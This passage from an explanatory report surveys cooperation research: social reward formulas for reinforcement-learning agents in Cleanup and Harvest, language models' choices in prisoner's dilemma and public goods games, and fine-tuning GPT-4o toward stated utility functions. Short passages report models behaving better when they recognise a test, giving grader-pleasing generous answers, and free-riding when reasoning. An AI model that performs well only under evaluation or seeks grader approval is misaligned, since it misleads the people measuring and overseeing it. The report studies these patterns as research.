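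The mixed populations avoided this, but the experiment doesn't show how much of their success came from the mixing. McKee and colleagues trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the mixed populations in the last row are both more varied and a little less self-denying than the altruistic ones. We can compare mixed and uniform populations directly only at 45°, where the mixed ones got 764 in Harvest and the uniform ones got 666. Both kinds got almost nothing in Cleanup.

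Within two of the mixed populations, agents with higher targets behaved more cooperatively. In Cleanup, they removed more waste and went to the river while there were still apples to eat. In Harvest, they left more of the last apples in a patch and stayed farther apart, so they didn't strip the same patch together.

### Altruism and fairness together

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper posted only in July 2026, combine the two motives in one formula. It comes from the same family that Andreoni and Miller fitted to their students' giving:

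*U* = [(1 − *s*) × ownᵏ + *s* × otherᵏ]¹ᐟᵏ

When *k* = 1, the formula gives Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial reward. Lower values of *k* penalize inequality more. Suppose *s* = 0.5 and the agents can either get 10 each or have one get 24 and the other nothing. With *k* = 1, the unequal outcome is better, at 12 against 10. With *k* = 0.2, its value falls to 0.75, while the equal outcome stays at 10. The researchers applied the formula to the rewards each agent would receive later, whereas Hughes and colleagues compared what agents had already received.

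One experiment used pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup in which cleaning failed half the time. With the combined formula, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse pairs. Selfish pairs always split into a cleaner and a free-rider, as did pairs in which each agent received the pair's average reward. The combined formula also produced the most points, 0.31 per step against 0.18 for the average-reward pairs.

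The researchers then varied each motive separately. More altruism led to more cleaning, but equality collapsed when altruism was extreme. More concern for fairness made the agents share the work and the apples more equally but had little effect on how much they cleaned. In Harvest, altruism stopped pairs from eating too much too soon, while fairness made little difference except at an extreme setting. The Harvest comparison with other methods is weaker evidence because it used a single random seed.

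### Estimating what others receive

All these agents can see exactly what reward the others get. A machine that deals with people, or with another company's machine, usually can't. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents that see what others do and observe during training but not what reward they receive. Each agent estimates the missing rewards from its own experience:

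1. It learns to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It also keeps a store of its past rewarded moments, so that an agent that spends all its time cleaning doesn't forget what an apple is worth.
2. It applies this model to the others' experiences, estimating what it would have received in their place.
3. It adds up the estimates in fading totals like those of Hughes and colleagues.
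4. It uses the totals in an ordinary formula for altruism or inequity aversion.

The researchers tried two ways of using the result. One adds the social term to the agent's reward. The other keeps the reward selfish but, during training, gives an action extra credit when the others then do better than the agent's own model predicted. They also tested a look-ahead, which adds the future reward the agent would expect if it were in another's position. Without this addition, an agent cleaning the river appears badly off even when apples are about to grow for it.

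The table compares average results for five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. Among the agents that estimate rewards, the altruists use the extra-credit method and the inequity-averse agents use the social reward with the look-ahead.

| Agents | Cleanup total | Cleanup poorest | Harvest total | Harvest poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5.4 | 211 | 27.9 |
| Altruistic, see rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
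| Altruistic, estimate rewards | 1,286 | 83.1 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity-averse, see rewards | 964 | 95.9 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimate rewards | 1,353 | 251.5 | 271 | 0.3 |

In Escape Room, some agents that estimated rewards reached the best total of 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents did better with estimates than with true rewards. The look-ahead probably explains this advantage, since adding it doubled the estimating agents' output and the agents that saw true rewards didn't have it.

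Estimated rewards worked least well in Harvest, where altruists that saw the true rewards produced over 50% more than those that used estimates. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the reward model was the cause. It relied on image features that the agent had learned for choosing actions, and the 50-point penalty for being hit by the beam dominated what the model learned.

The look-ahead also failed when agents could see only the area around them. In Cleanup, the inequity-averse agents earned nothing, although they still estimated rewards almost perfectly. Agents that saw true rewards failed in the same way when the researchers gave them the look-ahead. Each agent based its expectations on the parts of the map it had seen, so it badly misjudged the prospects of agents elsewhere and reacted to gaps that didn't exist. The altruists that used the extra-credit method still produced about 1,280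 apples.

### The right term depends on the game

No single formula did best in every environment. Inequity aversion works well in Cleanup because free-riders get ahead of cleaners, and the penalty for being ahead pushes them to clean the river. In Harvest, selfish agents can ruin the orchard while their rewards stay almost equal. McKee and colleagues measured their equality at 0.90, and Wei and colleagues at 0.99. Penalizing agents for being ahead therefore has little effect there, while an altruistic agent gains directly from the apples that others eat later.

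The effects of envy are less predictable. In 2018 it preserved the orchard through fines, but in the table above, inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards lost an average of 1,935 points as a group. Only the beam can produce such losses. The average is very uncertain, so a few disastrous runs may account for most of the loss. An objective chosen because it worked in one of these games could easily make things worse in the other.

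### Who does the work

In the Cleanup table, the altruists that saw true rewards produced the most apples, but their poorest agent ate none. The richest ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96% of it. With seven agents, the total rose to 2,609, but two agents got nothing. In Harvest, one of the seven agents took about 560 of the group's 657 points.

This division of labour is consistent with the reward formula. An agent whose reward includes other agents' apples is rewarded for cleaning even if it eats none itself, and specialising saves walking back and forth. The arrangement is fine if all the agents belong to one owner who wants apples, but if each works for a different person, two of the five people in Cleanup have agents that mostly work for the others.

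Inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, but their total was about 12% lower. The estimates themselves didn't cause this, since altruists that added the same kind of estimates to their reward produced 1,512 apples and again left the poorest agent with none.

An even division of rewards in Harvest is also weak evidence that the agents care about each other. Mohamed and colleagues included a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward and ignored the other agents. The poorest agent in that control got 31.2, more than under any of the social formulas.

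In Escape Room, someone has to lose a point in every episode, so the outcome is fair only if agents take turns. Without further changes, the same three agents pulled the lever every time. In a modified version, each agent kept a record of everyone's estimated earnings over many episodes, and agents that had been ahead received smaller rewards. In groups of five inequity-averse agents, the poorest went from losing 1 point per episode to gaining 1.27, while the group's total fell from 17 to about 13.

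The total fell because the agents shared the job without coordinating. Each pulled the lever first with a probability of about 0.35. If they chose independently, exactly three of the five would pull at once 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 18% of the time, which matches the observed rate. Giving them a shared ledger of true earnings barely helped, because they still had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

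### Agents that differ

An agent that estimates others' rewards from its own may get them wrong. To test this, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Cleanup and 1 point to the rest. The poorest agent still earned more in groups that estimated rewards than in groups that saw the true ones. It earned 101 points rather than 1 among altruists, and 224 rather than 117 among inequity-averse agents.

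This result offers limited reassurance, because even the agents that saw the true values didn't adjust for them. The two that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and ended up with about twice the points. Agents that had to estimate the values were therefore at no disadvantage. Estimating another agent's values is harder when the two are rewarded for entirely different events. For example, a machine that has never been rewarded for sleep would learn nothing from its own rewards about what sleep is worth to a person.

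Seeing the true rewards can cause a different problem when agents start from unequal positions. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, describe a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence. Without the extra years, each would serve one year if both cooperated and two if both defected. If only one defected, the defector would serve none and the other would serve three.

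Suppose the prisoner with the conviction is inequity-averse, with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.6, and expects the other to cooperate. Without the extra years, he would cooperate, because cooperating would give him a utility of −1 and defecting −1.8. With the extra years, if he cooperates, he serves six years and the other serves one, so his utility is −6 − 5 = −11. If he defects, he serves five years and the other serves three, so his utility is −5 − 2 = −7. He therefore defects, because lengthening the other prisoner's sentence narrows a gap that neither of them caused.

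Demir and colleagues propose comparing agents by where each stands between its own worst and best results. On this scale, both prisoners score 0.67 when they cooperate, so neither is behind. In versions of the test games with unequal agents, their method led to cooperation faster than earlier methods did. But it removes the five extra years from the comparison, which is sensible for detecting who is cooperating and much less so for reducing disadvantage.

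### Learning the reward from group outcomes

A designer could judge how the whole group did instead of writing a social formula for each agent. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) rank pairs of complete episodes by a measure such as total output, equality, or how rarely agents attack each other. They train a network on these rankings to predict a reward for each agent's individual actions, and the agents then learn from these rewards. The designer can change the objective by changing only the ranking.

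In Harvest, this method brought behaviour closer to the chosen goals than standard rewards did. Caftory and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept, since they tested it in only one game. The rankings came from formulas computed on the results, so the designer still had to decide what a good outcome was. The experiment also doesn't show how well the method would work with human judgements, which are less consistent.

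### Limits of the games

Success in these games usually depended on careful tuning. For Cleanup with five agents, Mohamed and colleagues compared 108 settings and then tested the best ones on new random seeds. In Escape Room with five agents, only three of their 16 kinds of estimating agent got within 10% of the best total. The experiments show that some social reward can produce cooperation, but not that a designer could pick the right one in advance. Designers would usually have to, because they can't test a hundred versions of a machine on the people it will deal with.

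The agents also had millions of steps to adapt to each other, and most of their partners were learning in the same way. A machine that meets strangers has much less time, and some of the strangers may be looking for cooperators to exploit. The games also leave out disagreements about what counts as helping, because an apple is worth a known number of points and cleaning always helps.

High scores also don't show that an agent has come to care about the others. Researchers mostly tested agents in the game they had trained in, where an agent that had only learned a habit of cleaning would score just as well. Changing the game, for example so that clean water killed the apple trees, could distinguish caring from habit.

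## Language models in games of cooperation

The agents in Cleanup and Harvest learned from a reward that researchers had specified. The objective of a language model such as GPT-4o or Claude comes from several sources. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large body of human writing, which includes descriptions of kindness and revenge as well as game theory textbooks. They then train it to give answers that people or other AI systems prefer, and answers that pass automatic checks, for example in mathematics and coding. Finally, whoever deploys the model gives it written instructions.

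No one has to state at any stage of a language model's training how much it should care about another player's points. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) object in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* that human feedback leaves a model's values implicit, since training infers them from rankings of answers by people who may be unrepresentative and inconsistent. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) write in *What Do LLMs Want?* that developers instil some tendencies on purpose, such as politeness, while others come unintentionally from the training text.

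Researchers therefore study these models much as Andreoni and Miller studied students, by observing their choices and fitting a utility function to those choices. The models' choices are often consistent. Cook and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models divided budgets very consistently, sometimes more so than people.

### GPT-4o in three games

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, play three games that Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger had earlier given to 112 people. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. In the trust game, the first player can invest some points, which then grow, and the second player either returns a share or keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes an equal or an unequal split.

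Each game had six sets of payoffs. The researchers asked the model what it would do in each role and what it expected other participants to do. They asked every question 50 times, each time in a new conversation, and limited answers to 20 characters, which left no room to reason in writing. They also tested o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models trained to reason before answering.

| | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini |
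|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first mover | 30% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 31% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Cooperates with a defector | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Invests in the trust game | 44% | 97% | 0% | 1% |
| Returns a share | 33% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% | 2% | 1% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o's cooperation rate barely changed with the payoffs. Between 18% and 43% of people cooperated as first movers, depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o's rate stayed between 94% and 100%. Raising the imaginary value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000 made almost no difference. GPT-4o predicted that 53% of other first movers would cooperate, far below its own rate, whereas people's predictions were close to their own behaviour.

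The two reasoning models behaved almost exactly like a selfish Homo economicus. They accepted every unequal split, because rejecting it would have left them with less.

### More guilt than envy

Lu and colleagues fitted a formula that combines Fehr and Schmidt's two penalties with the *κ* of Homo moralis. They estimated GPT-4o's aversion to being ahead (*β*) at 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people, and its aversion to being behind (*α*) at 0.04, compared with 0.16 for people. In this report's prisoner's dilemma, a player with GPT-4o's parameter values would cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, while a player with the human values would always defect. The researchers warn that such numbers only summarise behaviour and don't describe what happens inside the model.

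Other studies have found a similar imbalance. According to *LLM economicus?* (2024), language models show more guilt and less envy than people. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a *β* of 0.54 for Google's Gemma, which accepted any positive offer when it was the responder. Cook and colleagues had open-weight models divide a sum between themselves and someone else. Most split it nearly evenly, and the estimated inequality aversion was stronger than is typical of people.

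A good assistant would behave in roughly this way, since it would mind taking too much but hardly mind getting too little. Training on human approval may well produce this pattern, though none of these experiments isolates that cause.

### Reasoning and free-riding

The contrast between GPT-4o and the o-series models suggests that reasoning makes a model more selfish. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues found something similar in a public goods game (*Corrupted by Reasoning*, 2025). Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, a copy got 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. The copies could also choose between a group with rewards and punishments and one without. The prompts didn't give the models a goal.

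| Model | Average contribution | Share contributing 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 on average. They also gave more punishments than rewards, while every model gave more rewards.

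But the table compares models that differ in many ways besides reasoning. Within o3-mini, contributions were higher with more reasoning effort, the opposite of what the main finding would suggest, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

A cleaner test keeps the model the same and changes only how much it reasons. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) did this with GPT-4o in a public goods game played once by groups of four. When the model worked through five or six reasoning steps before choosing, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%. Asking it to reflect on its answer reduced cooperation by 58%. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), several models that answered without written reasoning always or almost always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but their behaviour in some other games varied enormously from run to run. So when models answer at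 once, their cooperation may be partly a habit tied to a familiar game.

Reasoning alone can't explain why a model defects, since defecting is rational only for a player that wants nothing but its own points. In one of the public goods games, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", an aim nobody had given it. Training on scored tasks may encourage a model to treat any points as something to maximise. If so, a model trained differently could reason just as well and still cooperate.

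### Models of 2026

Newer evidence supports that possibility. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The prisoner's dilemma used the same points as the one in this report and lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. They played against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always defecting.

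Across 25 language models, the developer predicted how often a model cooperated better than its reasoning ability, size or generation did. The four larger Anthropic models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 71.5%, compared with about 56% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time. Reasoning made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated in 28.5% of cases, compared with 26.5% for its "Thinking" version. The models were much more alike in games that required coordination or thinking several steps ahead.

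The free-riding observed in 2025 was therefore not a general effect of reasoning, but it seems to persist in small OpenAI models, since GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 6.3% of the time. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four newer models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

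Since repetition can make even selfish players cooperate, the last round, when nobody can punish a defection, is more revealing. Affonso found three patterns:

- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and 57% of the time in the last. (People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round of such games.)
- Gemini 3 Pro began at 87% and was still above 54% in round nine, but never cooperated in round ten.
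- GPT-5 Nano defected almost always from the start.

Gemini 3 Pro behaved like a selfish player protecting its reputation. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a final goal for Claude, but concedes that the model may simply not tend to reason backwards from the last round. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports similar differences in the last round: Claude 4.6 kept cooperating with generous partners, GPT-5.2 reliably defected, and Gemini 3's choice depended on the circumstances. A partner who knew which model it was facing could use these differences to decide when to defect.

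Cooperation rates also changed sharply between versions. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8% over three generations, while OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% to 38.5% and then 6.3%. Affonso describes a 33-fold fall at OpenAI, based on comparing a Mini model with a smaller Nano model; between Mini models the fall is eightfold. Even an eightfold fall would matter to a business that upgrades its negotiating agent and expects the new version to behave like the old one. Several of these models already have successors, which may behave differently again.

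### Familiar games and recognised tests

Language models are trained on text that discusses the prisoner's dilemma. Cook and colleagues found that recent models often refer to game theory and behavioural economics in their written reasoning, and warn that a model may act "more like an economics student than a simulated agent". Researchers often avoid the game's usual vocabulary as a precaution. Affonso, for example, gave the options arbitrary labels, though a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

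Wording can also change the result. When Cook and colleagues presented the division of a sum as a currency exchange, models kept more for themselves. Even a switch from the first to the third person changed their choices. Lu and colleagues found a still larger effect. Their main results come from instructions they had rewritten for a machine, with which GPT-4o cooperated with defectors 2% of the time. With the instructions that the human participants had read, it did so 95% of the time. This difference would matter to a designer, because the first wording produces a conditional cooperator and the second produces an agent that anyone can exploit. The researchers rather underplay it, calling their results robust because GPT-4o cooperates a great deal in both cases.

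A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Cook and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context implied that someone would judge its answers. If a model has learned that graders like fairness, its equal splits may reflect the kind of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured. The problem is worse when the points are imaginary, because the model loses nothing by being generous. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) partly addresses this problem in a different setting by making 20 models carry out the tasks they choose. Even so, models don't always choose what looks good. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed social dilemmas in explicitly moral contexts and found that models often failed to act morally when doing so reduced their payoff.

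Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano were presumably trained on the same textbooks, and both received the same prompt, so neither memorization nor a tendency to give pleasing answers can easily explain why they behave so differently. The differences between models therefore seem real, but an estimate of *α* or *β* from one prompt is a poor predictor of how the same model will behave in another setting.

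### Describing preferences in the prompt

The simplest way to give a language model an objective is to describe the objective to it. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o either that it was purely self-interested or that it balanced self-interest against what would happen if everyone acted as it did. The table shows how often it cooperated in the sequential prisoner's dilemma under each description.

| | No description | Self-interested | Moral |
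|---|---|---|---|
| As first mover | 97% | 66% | 99% |
| With a cooperator | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| With a defector | 2% | 34% | 0% |

A selfish second mover should always defect, but GPT-4o, when given the selfish description, cooperated with every cooperator and became more generous to defectors. The moral description hardly changed the model's behaviour in this game, but in the ultimatum game it reduced the model's acceptance of unequal splits from 92% to 52%.

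This test was hard because the model still had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. The researchers accept that a more detailed prompt could produce the right moves, but argue that it would amount to dictating a rule for each game. They wanted a model that would use its preferences to work out the right move in a game nobody had prepared it for.

### Training in a utility function

GPT-4o was trained to imitate worked examples to create two agents, a "rational" one based on Homo economicus and a "moral" one based on Homo moralis with *κ* = 0.5. Each agent was trained on 400 examples of sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Each example contained the game, a step-by-step calculation and the best strategy according to the agent's utility function. To distinguish the agents' preferences from altruism and inequity aversion, 80% of the examples used games in which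 an altruistic or inequity-averse player would have chosen differently.

The partner in these calculations is assumed to behave like an average person in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment. In one example for the rational agent, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. As second mover, the agent should always defect, because defecting earns 90 instead of 81 if the first mover cooperated, and 38 instead of 34 if the first mover defected. As first mover, it expects 28% of partners to return its cooperation, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2. It expects 11% to cooperate after a defection, so defecting has an expected payoff of 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7. The selfish choice for the first mover is therefore to cooperate.

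The table gives the two agents' behaviour after training.

| | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first mover | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0% | 6% |
| Invests in the trust game | 100% | 99% |
| Returns a share | 55% | 88% |
| Proposes an equal split | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 56% | 49% |

The agents behave clearly differently from each other as second movers in the prisoner's dilemma, and the rational one behaves very differently from the original GPT-4o. It is impressive that 400 examples could produce these differences.

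The rational agent's first moves are less convincing, because they often contradict its stated beliefs. In one dilemma, each player got 45 if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 90 and the cooperator got 10. The agent predicted that 50% of partners would cooperate if it cooperated and 47% if it defected. Cooperating therefore had an expected payoff of 27.5 and defecting about 50, yet the agent always cooperated. Lu and colleagues suspect that they selected too many examples in which cooperating first was correct, so the agent may have learned to do it out of habit.

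Its selfishness also didn't fully carry over to the other games. In a trust game where it could keep 90 or return a share and be left with 50, it returned the share 82% of the time. In an ultimatum game where accepting brought 15 and rejecting brought 10, it always rejected. In a variant without cues about the agent's identity, it returned a share only 9% of the time on average, so details of the training mattered a lot.

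The moral agent cooperated with cooperators every time, although with payoffs of 90, 55, 20 and 10 its formula favours defecting on them. The agent is equally likely to play either role. It would get 55 if everyone cooperated with cooperators, and an average of 50 if every second mover exploited the first, a loss of 5. But it expected 90% of its actual partners to cooperate as first movers, so exploiting them would gain it an average of 0.5 × 0.9 × 35 = 15.75 points. The formula weights these two considerations equally, so the gain should outweigh the loss. The agent's behaviour therefore departs from what the designers specified, even though most people would see it as better conduct than the formula requires.

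Lu and colleagues also estimated each agent's preferences from its behaviour, to see whether they would recover the values used in training.

| | *α* (envy) | *β* (guilt) | *κ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Rational agent, intended | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rational agent, estimated | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral agent, intended | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moral agent, estimated | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

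The moral agent's *κ* came fairly close to its target, but the rational agent's *κ* moved in the wrong direction, and both agents kept much of GPT-4o's guilt. The researchers point out that *κ* is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to act as it does, because the outcome it predicts is then the same as the outcome it imagines if everyone acted alike.

On standard benchmarks, the fine-tuned GPT-4o showed less social bias and better resisted attempts to get around its safeguards, and its factual accuracy hardly changed. But all of these results come from one model from 2024. Newer models start from very different dispositions, so the same training examples might affect them differently.

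### Self-driving cars and prices

Lu and colleagues then tested the agents on problems unlike those they were trained on. In the first, a self-driving car must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians. GPT-4o and both trained agents always judged it moral to sacrifice the passenger, and 74–79% of people made the same judgement. The test therefore showed no difference between the agents, and GPT-4o's safety training may already have made that answer more likely.

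A second version asked the agent which car it would buy. The agent had to imagine riding with a family member or a coworker, with 20 pedestrians in danger. The table shows the average willingness to buy each kind of car, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | People | GPT-4o | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that saves most lives, with family | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Car that saves most lives, with coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
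| Car that protects passengers, with family | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Car that protects passengers, with coworker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

According to the researchers, the rational agent became less willing to buy the car that saves most lives when its family was at risk, as one would expect of a self-interested agent, while the moral agent treated everyone alike. The figures fit the claim about the moral agent better than the claim about the rational agent. The rational agent was asked to imagine itself in the car both times, so a selfish buyer would have wanted the protective car both times, but the agent almost never did. Caring more about a relative than a coworker isn't strictly selfish either. The spread of the answers implies that the average of 20 came from the agent giving 100 in 40 of the 200 runs and 0 in the other 160, rather than from a consistently weak preference.

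The other test was a market with two sellers, where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. Two copies of an agent set prices for 300 rounds. One prompt stressed long-run profit and the other encouraged undercutting. Each condition had three runs, and the table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

| | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
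| Rational agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral agents charged the least and reacted least to the prompt. Lu and colleagues regard prices below the competitive level as consistent with Kantian preferences, but the formula implies prices above that level. Like the Kantian pricing algorithms discussed earlier, two sellers with *κ* = 0.5 would raise their prices, in this market to about 1.71, even if they met only once. So the low prices must have another source. Perhaps training on moral reasoning about one game made the model act more like its general idea of a moral agent, which might include not overcharging.

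When a moral agent faced a rational one, both charged about 1.67 with the profit prompt and 1.49 with the other prompt. The moral agent rarely changed its price once it had settled on one, and this seems to have helped the rational agent keep its own price high.

### Moral rewards

Tennant and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of worked examples. They trained Gemma2-2b, a very small open model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector got 4 points instead of 5. The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" to avoid reminding the model of the textbook game. They compared four rewards:

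| Reward | Behaviour learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| Own points | Defects |
| Minus 3 for defecting on a partner who has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | Mostly cooperates, and almost never breaks the rule |
| Both players' points added together | Cooperates |
| Own points, with the same penalty of 3 | Cooperates about half the time, but avoids breaking the rule |

The selfish model learned to defect even though lasting cooperation with tit-for-tat would have earned it 3 points a round instead of 1. The model with only the penalty learned to cooperate more than its reward required, since defecting on a defector carried no penalty. When the researchers rewarded a model for its own points and then switched to one of the purely moral rewards halfway through training, it unlearned much of its selfishness.

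A rule against betraying cooperators requires remembering only the other player's last move, whereas a reward for the combined score also requires knowing the other player's points.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with new labels for the moves. The model trained with the penalty still almost never defected on a cooperator. The one trained on the combined score cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where the combined score was highest if players defected. It had apparently learned to cooperate by habit rather than to maximise the combined score. Swapping the meanings of the original labels also changed the models' behaviour, so part of what they had learned depended on particular words.

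*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the new games were too similar to the training game to show much about generalisation. *Pedagogical Games* provides a stronger test. It used moral rewards to train a model on purely numerical games with no moral language, then tested it in unrelated interactive environments, where it took up to 35% fewer harmful actions. The model improved only after training on repeated public goods games, not two-player reciprocity games, and only when the difficulty of the training games suited its ability. The prisoner's dilemma, which most of these experiments use, may therefore be a poor way to teach a model to cooperate.

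## When rival designers choose objectives

A designer who trains a cooperative agent still has to deploy it among agents designed by others. How well her objective serves her depends on the objectives the other designers chose, so choosing an objective is itself a game. The players are the principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf the agents act, and each may care only about its own payoff.

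### The designers' dilemma

Suppose each designer can build either a selfish agent or one that always cooperates. The agents earn the same points as players who defect or cooperate in the original prisoner's dilemma, so the designers now face that dilemma themselves. A designer who wants points for her side does better to build a selfish agent, whatever her rival builds.

Designers have a better option if agents can see each other's objectives before they play. They can build a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with cooperative agents and defects on selfish ones. The table lists the points each agent in the left-hand column earns.

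| | Against a selfish agent | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish agent** | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 1 | 3 | 3 |

(This assumes that two conditional cooperators trust each other.)

A designer who builds a conditional cooperator instead of a selfish agent scores the same against a selfish rival and 2 points more against a conditional cooperator. A selfish agent scores higher only against unconditional cooperators. But unconditional cooperators can spread unnoticed among conditional ones, because they earn just as much there and are simpler to build. If a fraction *u* of a cooperative population is unconditional, a selfish newcomer earns 5*u* + (1 − *u*) = 1 + 4*u* on average, which is more than the 3 that cooperators earn with each other once *u* exceeds one half.

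If objectives are hidden, a cooperator can't tell which partners are selfish. When a share *p* of agents cooperates with everyone, a selfish agent's average payoff is 1 + *p* higher than a cooperator's, just as in the single game, so the advantage of selfishness grows as cooperation becomes more common. Conditional cooperators avoid this loss by defecting unless they are confident that their partner will cooperate.

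### Managers who don't maximise profit

A principal can gain by choosing an agent whose goals differ from its own, a point the economist Thomas Schelling made about bargaining in 1960. For example, a principal who cares only about money would benefit from sending the envious responder described earlier (*α* = 2), who rejects any offer below $40 out of $100, to negotiate with a selfish proposer. The proposer will offer $40 to avoid getting nothing. This works only if the proposer knows what the responder is like and the principal cannot step in and accept less.

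But both sides can do this. If each sends an agent that refuses anything below $60, they will never agree. Hadfield and Koh warn of such a "race to the bottom" when people choose the preferences of their AI bargainers. The choice is more limited with human negotiators, who already have their own preferences, but a designer can in principle give a machine almost any preferences.

The same reasoning applies to firms. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied owners who set their managers' incentives by contract. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, owners reward managers for output as well as profit. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is $60 minus the total number of units. Each manager can either maximise profit or act as if each unit sold were worth an extra $12. The table gives the two firms' profits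 before managers' pay.

| | Rival's manager maximises profit | Rival's manager also values output |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager maximises profit** | $400, $400 | $256, $448 |
| **Manager also values output** | $448, $256 | $288, $288 |

An aggressive manager produces more, and a rival who expects this cuts back. Each owner therefore prefers an aggressive manager whatever the other does, and both end up with less profit than if both had told their managers to maximize profit. Customers benefit because total output rises from 40 units to 48 and the price falls from $20 to $12.

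When firms compete by setting prices for differentiated goods, the distortion goes the other way. Owners reward sales less than profit would justify, so their managers undercut each other less, the firms gain and customers pay more. Fershtman and Judd conclude that a principal will generally distort its agent's incentives when the agent competes with other principals' agents. When firms compete on output, uncertainty about costs reduces the distortion, and correlation between the firms' costs increases it. A company that publishes a less aggressive objective for its pricing software may therefore be softening competition rather than showing concern for customers.

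### Evolving preferences

Competition can shape agents even if their designers don't reason all this out, because developers copy products that sell and drop those that don't. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a model of this kind of process, the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992 to explain human preferences. In it, preferences determine how agents behave, while material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Agents that value fairness will act fairly, but they will become more common only if fairness earns them higher payoffs than the alternatives would.

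The results depend on whether agents can see each other's preferences. If they can, and they meet at random, evolution usually favours something other than selfishness, because an agent's preferences change how others treat it. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that this advantage disappears when preferences are hidden. A stable population then plays a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that everyone defects.

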